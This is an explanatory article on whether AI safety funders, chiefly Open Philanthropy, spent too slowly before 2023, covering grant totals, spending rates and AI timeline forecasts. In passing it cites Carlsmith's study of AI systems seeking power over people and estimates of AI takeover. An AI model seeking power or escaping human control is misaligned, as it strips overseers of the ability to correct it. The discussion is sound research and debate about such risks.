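# The criticism that AI safety philanthropy spent too slowly before it expanded from 2023

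## What are AI safety funders accused of, and who are they?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. The companies that build AI pay for part of this work. Most of the other funding since 2015 has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software firm Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advises them on their giving. A few smaller funders supplied most of the rest.

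Critics say these funders gave too little and too late. The funders had billions of dollars and thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive within a few decades and might end in catastrophe. Critics usually place the end of the slow period in 2023, when public interest in AI surged after the release of ChatGPT. That date is doubtful, because the main funders' spending on AI safety seems to have fallen in 2023, and in March 2025 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), still described his organisation as catching up in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

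### The funders

Moskovitz and Tuna hold their philanthropic money in a foundation, Good Ventures, which they started in 2011. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) puts their wealth at $20 billion. In 2010 they signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by rich people to give away at least half of their wealth. They write in *Our Story* that they wanted from the start to give away the vast majority of theirs. Coefficient Giving (2025) adds that they have committed to doing so within their lifetimes, which philanthropists call "spending down".

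Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Open Philanthropy's staff look for projects, assess them and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for them. The arrangement grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Open Philanthropy, which Tuna chairs, became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

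Because of this division of labour, "Open Philanthropy spent too slowly" can refer to either of two decisions. The donors decide how fast to spend their fortune, while the staff decide which grants are good enough and how many they can process. The two are connected because the organisation can advise the donors on pace. In 2025 Berger called it an open question whether his organisation should advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI risks.

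AI is also only one of about a dozen causes Open Philanthropy funds, including malaria, farm animal welfare and housing, so neither the fortune nor the organisation's total giving is an AI safety budget. Some of the best-known numbers in this dispute cover all of these causes.

Three other funders come up repeatedly.

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund dates from 2019 and runs on the money of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. It holds grant rounds in which invited evaluators compare applications, and most of its grants aim at reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity.
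- The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time.) It makes small grants, mostly between $5,000 and $200,000, to individuals and new projects. Open Philanthropy supplied part of its money for some years, so adding the two funders' totals together risks counting some dollars twice.
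- The FTX Future Fund drew on the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In July 2022 Roman Ugarte, in *Dissecting EA’s Balance Sheet*, reported its promise to give at least $100 million a year, and possibly $1 billion. FTX went bankrupt that November, before the fund was a year old.

### The terms of the dispute

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wrote that a system would probably qualify if it could do, unaided, all the work of the human scientists behind a technology that set off such a change, or if it could do the jobs that earn more than half of the world's wages at a similar cost to employing people. Karnofsky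 wanted a looser term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can do. An AI that sped up science enormously could be transformative even if it was mediocre at most things.

A person's "timelines" are their probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI, or AGI, arrives. People often quote only the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not, but the median doesn't show how much probability they give to much earlier or later dates. Someone can have a distant median and still have a reason to hurry. Karnofsky, for example, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, while also thinking it quite plausible that the technology was over a century away.

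The "spending rate" is the share of a funder's available capital that it gives away in a year. A foundation with $20 billion that makes $200 million of grants has a spending rate of 1%. The "funding bar" is the lowest expected value per dollar at which the funder will make a grant rather than keep the money. A high bar lowers the spending rate, but so does a shortage of proposals or of staff to read them. An outsider who sees only the low rate cannot tell which of these caused it, and much of the later argument depends on the cause.

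"Field-building" means spending that creates future researchers and organisations, for example through fellowships, courses and mentoring. MATS, a research mentoring programme that Open Philanthropy funds, now trains more than 100 aspiring AI safety researchers a year, according to Berger. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems reliable, understandable and aligned with what people intend. It excludes policy work.

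### Four complaints

Critics tend to run four complaints together. They need different evidence, and a funder could be guilty of one and innocent of the others.

The simplest accusation is that funders spent too little each year for the size of the problem. Even one of the funders, Karnofsky, judged in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2016 that the amount of work under way was "well short of what it productively could be". Years later, when Open Philanthropy said it hoped to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks, some readers of the Effective Altruism Forum found even this far too cautious. They roughly estimated that AI got at most $150 million a year and would get perhaps $300 million after a doubling, from donors able to spend more than $20 billion, at a time when many close observers expected AGI within ten years.

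*$1 billion is not enough*, a forum post from 2026, extends the same complaint to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had just promised to give at least $1 billion over the coming year. The post calls this far too little for a body with over $150 billion, and points out that a rule requiring it to pay out 5% of its assets each year would mean giving more than $7 billion. This argument combines two separate criticisms, that the total is too small and that the rate of spending is too low. A fund with $10 million that gave away half of it in a year would have a very high spending rate but would still leave the field short of money.

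The criticism with the clearest record from before 2023 is that funders released too little of their capital each year. Benjamin Todd made it in July 2021 in *Is effective altruism growing?*, published by 80,000 Hours, the careers charity he co-founded. He estimated that donors connected with effective altruism had committed about $46 billion and were giving about $420 million a year, which he described as just over 1%, though his own table puts it closer to 0.9%. At a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders, the median view was that donors should give 3% a year.

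Todd warned that his figures were extremely rough, and they have weaknesses as evidence about AI safety. They cover all causes, whereas in early 2020 he thought that donors focused on the long-term future, who paid for most AI safety work, were giving more like 3%. Also, $16.5 billion of the $46 billion belonged to the FTX founders, whose wealth disappeared the following year.

Without FTX, the rate was still about 1%. Todd attributed about 60% of the giving, or roughly $250 million a year, to Open Philanthropy, and put its and Good Ventures' combined capital at $22.5 billion. Moskovitz's fortune was growing much faster than it was being given away. The Forbes estimates that 80,000 Hours cites put it at $8 billion in 2015 and $25 billion in 2021, an average gain of nearly $3 billion a year. A couple who mean to spend down their fortune would eventually have to give more, and Todd thought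 they would need to reach about $1 billion a year fairly soon. But he considered a low rate only a weak argument for giving faster, because the quality of the available grants also matters. A year later, Ugarte included the FTX Future Fund's planned giving and got 1.4%, still under half of the 3% target.

Ozzie Gooen, a researcher in the effective altruism community, wrote, most likely in late 2024, that Open Philanthropy had given surprisingly little support to technical AI safety "in the last few years", with perhaps one full-time grantmaker, while it seemed to do more for recruitment and community building. Others on the forum also worried about the recruits, since programmes were training hundreds of people for research that few funders would then pay them to do. Peter Favaloro, who was then building a new technical grantmaking team at Open Philanthropy, replied that a shortage of grantmakers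 had held back its technical safety grantmaking over the previous year or two. Berger conceded the wider point in March 2025. The critics made these remarks during the shortage but after 2023 had begun, so the remarks were not an early warning that the funders ignored.

The final complaint is that the beliefs behind the budget were wrong. In December, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) charged in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that forecasts which put AGI too far off, and the danger too low, had controlled who got funding. Yudkowsky has a stake in the dispute, since he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which sought Open Philanthropy's money. He had criticized the forecasting method in print in 2021, so that part of his case doesn't rely on hindsight. His account of how the forecasts steered the grants is retrospective, and he posted it as a claim for insiders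 to refute, which several tried to do.

### Three defences

The funders and their supporters answer that there was little worth funding. Favaloro reports that when Open Philanthropy tried to find out what it was missing in technical safety, it was somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to start. They also argue that money and attention could have done harm by drawing more people and capital into building powerful AI, leaving less time to make it safe. Finally, they say that high standards for funding kept the research good, and that looser standards would have filled a small field with weak work.

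### The sequence of events, 2015 to 2025

- 2015: Open Philanthropy starts supporting AI safety. It co-funds a call for research proposals from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, whose grant programme gets most of its money from Elon Musk.
- 2016: In May Karnofsky announces that AI risk will be a major priority for the year, more in senior staff time than in money. Open Philanthropy then grants $5.5 million to launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. An article reposted in October as Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) puts its AI giving to date at about $7.5 million.
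- 2017: Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell and makes a large grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Its giving across all causes reaches $200–300 million a year. According to 80,000 Hours, it then chose to hold that level for several years while it evaluated its progress and built up its staff.
- 2020: Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulates a forecast with a median date for transformative AI about 30 years away.
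- 2021: Todd publishes his estimate of a 1% spending rate in July.
- 2022: The FTX Future Fund opens in February. Open Philanthropy raises its funding bar during the year. In November FTX collapses, and OpenAI releases ChatGPT at the end of the same month.
- 2023: Several small grantmakers start up. Open Philanthropy advertises 16 posts on its catastrophic risk teams in the autumn, when Cotra is the only member of staff working mainly on technical safety grants.
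- 2024: Favaloro takes over those grants late in the year, after a failed search for a senior outside hire, and recruits a team.
- 2025: Open Philanthropy opens a request for proposals in technical AI safety, a public call that names the research it wants, and plans to award at least $40 million. Berger's admission follows in March, the change of name in November and Yudkowsky's post in December.

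## How much was spent on AI safety each year?

There are no official annual figures, but the large funders publish most of their grants, and outsiders have added them up. The fullest count is Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, first posted in 2023 and updated in January 2025. It covers grants meant to reduce risks from advanced AI and excludes work on nearer problems such as bias, privacy and unemployment. By his count, the main funders' giving rose from about $1 million in 2015 to almost $120 million in 2022, then fell by nearly a third in 2023 and stayed at that level in 2024.

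Three other sources fill gaps in these figures or help check them. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) covers the early years and includes company research. 80,000 Hours estimated that donors connected with effective altruism spent about $40 million in 2019. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer (2022), gives a figure for Open Philanthropy's spending in 2021.

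The table is in millions of dollars. The figures are McAleese's unless a cell names another source. A dash means the fund did not yet exist or had closed, and an empty cell means only the combined total is given here. The combined totals up to 2021 come from the spreadsheet behind the 2023 version of his chart, and later totals are the sums of their rows.

| Year | Open Philanthropy | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Long-Term Future Fund | FTX Future Fund | Combined | Other estimates of the field's total |
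|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | – | – | – | 1.2 | Centre for Effective Altruism: 3.3 |
| 2016 | 6.6 | – | – | – | 6.6 | Centre for Effective Altruism: 6.6 |
| 2017 | | – | | – | 43 | Centre for Effective Altruism: 10.5 (forecast) |
| 2018 | | – | | – | 4.3 | |
| 2019 | | | | – | 64 | 80,000 Hours: about 40 |
| 2020 | | | | – | 20 | |
| 2021 | Center on Long-Term Risk: 80 | | | – | 91 | |
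| 2022 | 73 | 7 | 5 | 32 | 117 | |
| 2023 | 46 | 30 | 4.3 | – | 80 | |
| 2024 | 63.6 | 13.2 | 4 | – | 81 | McAleese: 111 |

### Why the totals jump about

The totals swing because McAleese counts each grant in the year the funder made it, even if the recipient spends the money over several years. The nine-tenths drop in 2018 therefore doesn't mean that AI safety work shrank by that much. Open Philanthropy's large grant to OpenAI, for example, is counted in 2017. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million to last five years, or $2.2 million a year, but the data count all $11 million in 2021. A few grants of this size can determine a year's total. Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant is $1.67 million, more than six times its median of $257,000.

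The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to count money in the year the work was done. For example, it assumed that researchers funded by the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. It forecast spending of $10.5 million for the whole field in 2017 (McAleese quotes this as about $9 million). The grant databases show four times as much for that year from a handful of funders. Part of the gap is due to the forecast, which was made in February 2017 and which its author called a very loose guess, but most of it probably arises because the databases date the same money differently.

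Both methods give $6.6 million for 2016, but only by coincidence. Most of Open Philanthropy's total that year was the grant to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had barely started spending. The Centre for Effective Altruism added up the budgets of more than 50 organisations, including rough guesses for safety researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Averaged over pairs of years to reduce noise, the combined totals were about $4 million a year in 2015–16, $24 million in 2017–18, $42 million in 2019–20, $104 million in 2021–22 and $81 million in 2023–24. Funding therefore grew quickly for seven years and then fell. Roughly two-thirds of the fall comes from the loss of the FTX Future Fund, which had made about $32 million of AI safety grants in around six months. The $32 million may be too high, since FTX's bankruptcy probably stopped some of the grants from being paid in full.

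### Money counted twice, and money not counted

About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, which gave it another $3.1 million in 2023. McAleese removed these transfers from his chart, but some double counting remains elsewhere. His 2024 total includes $10 million from a programme of the US government's National Science Foundation, and Open Philanthropy had supplied $5 million of that programme's $20 million over two years. The double counting amounts to a few million dollars a year and doesn't change the overall picture.

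Grants missing from Open Philanthropy's public database could matter more. The database generally omits money the organisation directs for donors other than Good Ventures. Berger put those donors' share at about 15% of the funds his organisation raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. He warned that the database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work. Some Good Ventures grants also reach the database months after approval, so a count made soon after a year ends will be too low. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a later guide for applicants, relies on the public grants in two of the organisation's funds, and its author says they do not know how much the nonpublic grants add.

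### What counts as AI safety?

The largest disagreements are about what to include. McAleese's wider total for 2024 is $111 million, or about $88 million excluding OpenAI's grants to outside researchers and money from the National Science Foundation and a fund set up by AI companies. A reader of McAleese's overview had earlier projected $189 million for the same year, including $30 million for safety teams inside AI companies, $20 million for a new British government taskforce and $30 million from the Future of Life Institute. The reader doubted the last figure because the institute seemed not to know how to spend its money.

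The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021, more than all the grants in the table put together. McAleese leaves the donation out of his chart. That seems right for a count of yearly spending, since most of the money stayed in the institute's accounts, but the donation would belong in a count of the money donors had made available for AI safety.

Spending on company and university research is harder to estimate. McAleese estimated the companies' contribution by multiplying the number of safety researchers by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. He got $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. For universities, his estimates ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much ordinary computer science counts as safety research, and he settled on $1 million in a normal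 year. This spending bears only indirectly on whether philanthropists spent too slowly, by affecting how neglected the field was and so how much good their next dollar could have done.

Open Philanthropy itself appears to use a much broader definition. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450–750 million, or four to seven times McAleese's total. The paper gives only the ratio, so readers can't see which grants make up the difference. They could include private giving, policy work and computer security. The gap between this estimate and the public grant data is a reason to treat McAleese's totals as a minimum.

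### Four figures for 2024

In October 2024 Thomas Barnes spent a few hours reviewing the technical AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's database. He left out policy grants and sorted the rest by research area, mostly from their titles, and warned that there would be mistakes. He found $28 million in technical grants so far that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. The rest went to several other areas, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

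Barnes also found that technical funding had fallen since a peak in 2022, and that funding for technical work other than evaluations had fallen by about 80%. His percentages imply that this other work received about $9 million in 2024, down from about $45 million in 2022. He worried that evaluations would show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them, and he thought very few of the grants aimed directly at making systems safe.

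Max Nadeau, who worked on these grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the analysis and said that many of the evaluation grants came from a single request for proposals on benchmarks. But he called $28 million a "modest underestimate" that wasn't comparable with the totals for 2022 and 2023, because two months of the year remained and the website didn't yet show every grant that Open Philanthropy had approved. He rejected the claim that few grants aimed directly at safety. He also defended evaluations, arguing that clear evidence of what models can do may persuade people to accept the burden of safeguards. Another reader pointed out that a separate Open Philanthropy team paid for much of the field-building in technical safety, so Barnes's count missed that spending.

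The underestimate was more than modest. In March 2025 Berger reported that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, of which about $25 million went to benchmarks. That leaves about $25 million for everything else, which is around 45% less than the $45 million implied for 2022, not 80% less. The comparison is loose because it sets 2024 commitments against 2022 public grants, and because Barnes's category of evaluations may be wider than Berger's benchmarks. Still, Barnes seems to have been right that this part of the portfolio shrank, but to have overestimated the fall.

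McAleese's $64 million for the same year has a different scope because he counted AI safety grants in general. His examples from earlier years include Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks and forecasts AI progress. If his figure and Berger's were both complete, only about $14 million would remain for policy, forecasting and everything else outside technical research. That looks low for an organisation whose separate AI policy team ran its own request for proposals that year. The public database was probably still missing grants when McAleese updated his figures in January 2025, though differences in how grants were categorised could also explain the low remainder.

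Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a fourth figure, $168 million in 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building. This is more than two and a half times McAleese's figure, even though it doesn't list policy work. If Berger's $50 million covers the technical research, field-building and security would have to account for the other $118 million. Security probably accounts for little of that, since Berger wrote that work on protecting AI models from theft had lacked a clear owner inside the organisation. Most of the gap must then come from field-building, money from other donors, or a looser definition of technical safety. Coefficient Giving has not published a breakdown that would show which.

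Three of the four numbers are roughly consistent. The $28 million is a partial count of the technical grants that Berger put at $50 million for the full year, and the $64 million is an incomplete public count of a broader category. The $168 million is probably closest to what critics mean by Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending, but there is no comparable figure for any earlier year.

### Share of giving and share of capital

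According to McAleese, Open Philanthropy had given away roughly $2.8 billion by about the end of 2023, of which about $336 million (12%) went to AI safety. In the earlier version of his overview, the share was also 12% ($307 million of $2.6 billion). He worked from public grants, so the true share is likely to be somewhat higher, particularly if he left out field-building that a different team paid for.

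The spending rate is much harder to estimate, because Open Philanthropy had not publicly set aside a fixed amount of capital for AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore assumed that at least one-sixth of Open Philanthropy's capital of about $17.8 billion was meant for AI. Open Philanthropy made $80 million of AI grants in 2021, which gives a spending rate of at most 2.7% (Cook and Corlouer print 2.6%). They put the FTX Future Fund's rate at no more than 1.9%, assuming that a tenth of its $16.6 billion was for AI. But the grants in that calculation cover only about half a year, so the annual rate was closer to twice that.

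This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that one-sixth of the capital was meant for AI. If the share was a third, Open Philanthropy's rate in 2021 was about 1.3%. If it matched AI's 12% share of past giving, the rate was 3.7%. The usual range of 1–3% a year therefore depends as much on what the donors intended as on what they spent. The 1% at the bottom of that range is Todd's estimate for all causes.

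The capital changed more than the grants did. Open Philanthropy reported that its available assets fell by half over a couple of years and then recovered half of the loss. If a funder had given the same dollar amount throughout, the share of its assets it spent would have doubled and then dropped by a third. Forbes's estimates of Moskovitz's wealth fell even further, from $25 billion in 2021 to $8.2 billion in October 2022. As a share of that wealth, AI safety grants rose from 0.3% in 2021 to 0.9% in 2022, although the grants fell from $80 million to $73 million. In 2024 the share was again about 0.3%, using McAleese's figure and Fortune's later estimate of $20 billion for the couple, or about 0.8% using the $168 million figure.

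Even the amount already spent was uncertain. Cook and Corlouer put Open Philanthropy's AI giving to date at $157 million in one part of their appendix and $243.5 million in another. With errors this large in both the amount spent and the amount available for AI, the estimates can't show whether the spending rate was 2% or 3%. It is safer to say that in every year up to 2024, the AI grants in the public data came to less than 1% of the donors' total wealth, and that the rate on whatever part of it they meant for AI was probably a low single-digit percentage.

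### When did spending rise?

In 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI safety grants rose from about $7 million to $30 million. The British government announced £100 million for its taskforce in April, a group of leading AI companies announced a $10 million safety fund in October, and OpenAI announced $10 million of research grants in December. People following the news that year could easily have concluded that AI safety had become well funded.

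But most of the new money came from governments and companies, and announced money is not always spent. Open Philanthropy's recorded grants fell by 37% in 2023, from $73 million to $46 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made up most of the difference, then cut its AI safety grants by more than half the next year. Together, the three funders that remained after FTX collapsed gave about $85 million in 2022, $80 million in 2023 and $81 million in 2024. Part of Open Philanthropy's drop could be due to the timing of its large multi-year grants, but the combined totals are close to flat and don't show a ramp-up.

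Open Philanthropy's recorded grants rose by 38% in 2024 but stayed below their 2022 level. Its own broader count then more than doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its giving to all causes grew by just over 50% in 2025. The broader count starts in 2024, so it could miss an earlier rise in field-building or in grants from other donors. Still, the available evidence suggests that the main funder's recovery began in 2024 and its ramp-up in 2025, about two years later than critics usually say.

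## Did the funders think transformative AI could be near?

The criticism that the funders were inconsistent, because they expected transformative AI soon but spent slowly, depends on what they believed at the time. From 2016, senior staff at Open Philanthropy took seriously the possibility that it would arrive early. But their best-known forecast, in 2020, gave a median date 30 years away, and its author moved that date about ten years closer in 2022.

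### Karnofsky changes his mind

In *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (January 2014), Karnofsky said he saw existential risks, those that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, "as really low probabilities in general". He thought that any disaster big enough to end economic progress should be about as frightening as extinction, and that guessing which disasters might kill everyone was too speculative to be much use. Yudkowsky answered that humanity's long-term fate probably depended on an unprecedented event, such as the arrival of self-improving AI. Karnofsky agreed that this could come unexpectedly.

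In Open Philanthropy's 2016 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that his views had changed "fairly dramatically" on several topics, including the importance of AI risk. His main technical advisers were his friends Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as relatively junior and not a representative sample of researchers.

Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years dates from that May. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that without this belief AI would probably still have been a focus area, but Open Philanthropy would not have given it such a high priority. So from the start, a chance of at least 10% was enough for him to make AI a high priority. He also saw "much room for debate" in the decision and called it a risk very worth taking.

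### The biological anchors forecast

Cotra's 2020 report, usually known as "biological anchors", estimates when somebody will be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative AI model. She set a high standard for "transformative". As Matthew Barnett points out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI would have to speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year.

Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She then assumed that this number would fall as algorithms improved, and that the amount of computation people could afford would grow exponentially until it reached the limits of the world economy. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible when people can afford the computation needed to train it.

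The first step is the hardest, because nobody knows how much computation is needed. Cotra used six hypotheses based on biology. Three of them assume a neural network comparable to the human brain and differ in its "horizon", roughly how long the network must act before it gets feedback it can learn from. A commenter copied the numbers below from her report into the discussion of Yudkowsky's post.

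| Hypothesis | What it is based on | Median operations needed in 2020 | Years for the requirement to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation a human brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network with quick feedback | 10³¹ | 3 |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 |
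| Long horizon | Brain-like network with the slowest feedback | 10³⁸ | 2 |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2 |

The highest estimate is ten trillion times the lowest. Cotra weighted the hypotheses and combined them, which gave a median of about 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who considered her framework the best available, got a median of around 2030 by changing the inputs to values he thought more realistic.

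Her assumptions about algorithms also pushed the date later. Her main source on the subject had found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Over 20 years, that pace would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 33,000, compared with about 100 if it halved every three years.

Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's whole approach was obviously wrong, since evolution and engineers build things in completely different ways. He asks why people don't admit that the intuition came first if the same framework can give 2030 or 2050. A commenter who used to work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI replies that the method is bad but better than any other way to forecast AI. He says similar comparisons between natural and artificial devices seemed to work in a few cases where people knew the answer, though he calls this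 support "very small and fragile". He thinks Cotra's date was too late mainly because she left out how much AI would speed up research before it became transformative.

Cotra herself shortened her median to about 2040 in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT.

### Carlsmith's 5%

The other document critics cite is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that gain power over people in pursuit of aims nobody intended. Carlsmith listed conditions that would all have to hold for this to end in catastrophe, such as people being able to build such systems and alignment being hard. He estimated the probability of each condition given the ones before it, then multiplied the probabilities. He originally estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and later raised it to more than 10%.

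Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Anyone who splits an event into enough steps, and gives none of them a very high probability, will get a low estimate however likely the event really is. Six steps at 60% each, for example, multiply to just under 5%. The multiplication is valid, so the objection weakens Carlsmith's estimate only if he set some of the probabilities too low or missed other routes to disaster.

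Carlsmith's 5% was also low by his colleagues' standards. In a 2021 survey, four Open Philanthropy staff members estimated the chance that the future would lose most of its potential value because AI systems did not do what their users intended. They answered 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. Four people are a tiny sample, but Carlsmith's estimate clearly wasn't a view shared across the organization.

### Yudkowsky's charge

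In his December 2025 post, Yudkowsky blames these forecasts for who got funded. He also accuses effective altruists in Oxford of the same errors and claims that Open Philanthropy publicly promoted its estimates at the expense of better ones. His direct evidence is his recollection that Open Philanthropy staff told him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's views were representative and would govern his institute's chances of a grant.

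This accusation is hard to combine with the charge of inconsistency. A funder who thinks AI is probably 30 years away and will probably turn out fine has a reason to spend slowly. If Yudkowsky is right, the funders were wrong about AI but spent sensibly given what they believed. His explanation fails if they really expected AI much sooner, and critics can then ask why the budget didn't reflect that.

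Yudkowsky also does not argue that the same people should have spent more. He thinks that grantmakers who tell researchers the danger is distant and unlikely tend to get papers that do more harm than good. On this view, more money under the same beliefs would have produced more of those papers. In a later answer under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he wrote that the odds of survival started at "Dead" and stayed there whatever Open Philanthropy or his own institute tried.

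He asked for counterevidence that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the danger had real power over substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He didn't count tolerance of internal dissent or the concession of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He compared that concession to a well-dressed expert on a sinking steamship announcing, while others try to fill the lifeboats, that the ship has a 10% chance of going down within a week.

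### What the replies establish

The replies partly support Yudkowsky's account of what people believed. The commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, who says he had some knowledge beyond the public record, agreed that a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin were fair summaries of Open Philanthropy's views around 2020, though they left out a great deal. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, thought Yudkowsky overstated the differences but was right about their direction.

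The evidence gives less support to the Oxford part of the charge. In 2017, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked eight people there to draw probability curves for when AGI would arrive, without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle estimate was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, said that some leading safety researchers had argued for five-year timelines that year, and that close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years. He had the impression that people around the organisation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

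According to these recollections, the Oxford researchers did not have long timelines, which makes the funders' position harder to defend. Although the institute did not control Open Philanthropy's money, the 2034 median shows that three years before Cotra's report, a much earlier date was a respectable opinion among people the funders knew well. One commenter also recalls a private event in 2018 where people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but would not say so publicly.

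It is harder to resolve whether the official beliefs determined the grants. A commenter called Buck argued that many staff aimed their grants at scenarios where AI came soon and was dangerous, even if they considered those scenarios less likely than not, because they thought they could do more good there. He thought most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks higher than 10%. He said a funder who planned only for distant, fairly safe AI would have made very different grants. The former Center for Human-Compatible AI researcher agreed that the official beliefs made little difference to technical grants. He added that Open Philanthropy staff had once refused to tell him their views because they didn't want researchers to adopt them to please a funder.

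Buck doesn't support his "most" with a count of grants. Karnofsky's 2016 statement is better evidence because he wrote it at the time and explicitly tied the cause's priority to the chance of early arrival. But in it he explains why there was an AI programme at all, and says little about how large it should be. The more Open Philanthropy aimed its grants at early arrival, as Buck says it did, the less it can cite long timelines to explain a slow pace. It would need another explanation, such as a shortage of good projects.

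There is firmer evidence of dissenting work inside the organisation. Two months after ChatGPT came out, Open Philanthropy published a report by Tom Davidson that modelled how AI could speed up its own development and implied considerably shorter timelines than Cotra's. An engineer who worked on it, commenting under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, said the basic model and argument existed by December 2021 and the report was nearly final before ChatGPT. Davidson had spent the intervening year adding features and responding to feedback, which suggests that the organisation wasn't holding the report back until its conclusions were respectable. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for research that undercut its best-known forecast. This counts against the claim that one view dominated the organisation, but it doesn't show that the model changed any grants.

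Karnofsky also dissented on risk before ChatGPT, writing in August 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was a leader of the organisation, so he had the kind of authority Yudkowsky was asking about. Yudkowsky replied that this, too, was an unhelpful thing to say on a sinking ship.

### Yudkowsky on incentives

Yudkowsky accepts that the staff were earnest, but thinks their beliefs were wrong because they unknowingly adopted opinions that would please the people whose respect they wanted. He calls this "the weighted average of facial expressions on people you care about". ChatGPT made short timelines respectable, so he disregards anything they came to believe afterwards.

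He suspects that people paid by the funder adjusted their views in the same way. His example is a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, who he says gave AI only a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. (AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.) He was apparently referring to a tournament held between June and October 2022, but a commenter who looked up its report found that the superforecasters had given this at least a 5% chance. Open Philanthropy says it did not specifically fund the tournament, though it recommended $6.3 million for the organisers' future research in December 2022.

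The forecasts also don't look like attempts to please Open Philanthropy. A commenter noted that Cotra, in her 2020 report, expected somebody to spend $1 billion training a single model by 2025, while the tournament's superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Anyone trying to please Open Philanthropy would have given a much higher figure.

Yudkowsky answered that a funder can also reward only the kind of criticism it finds comfortable. He said that Open Philanthropy's essay contest on AI had given all its prizes to entries arguing that transformative AI would arrive later or pose less risk. Open Philanthropy had cautioned that the winning essays did not represent its settled research preferences. The contest was judged in 2023, so by Yudkowsky's own rule about ChatGPT it is weak evidence for his theory.

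### What a 10% chance requires of a budget

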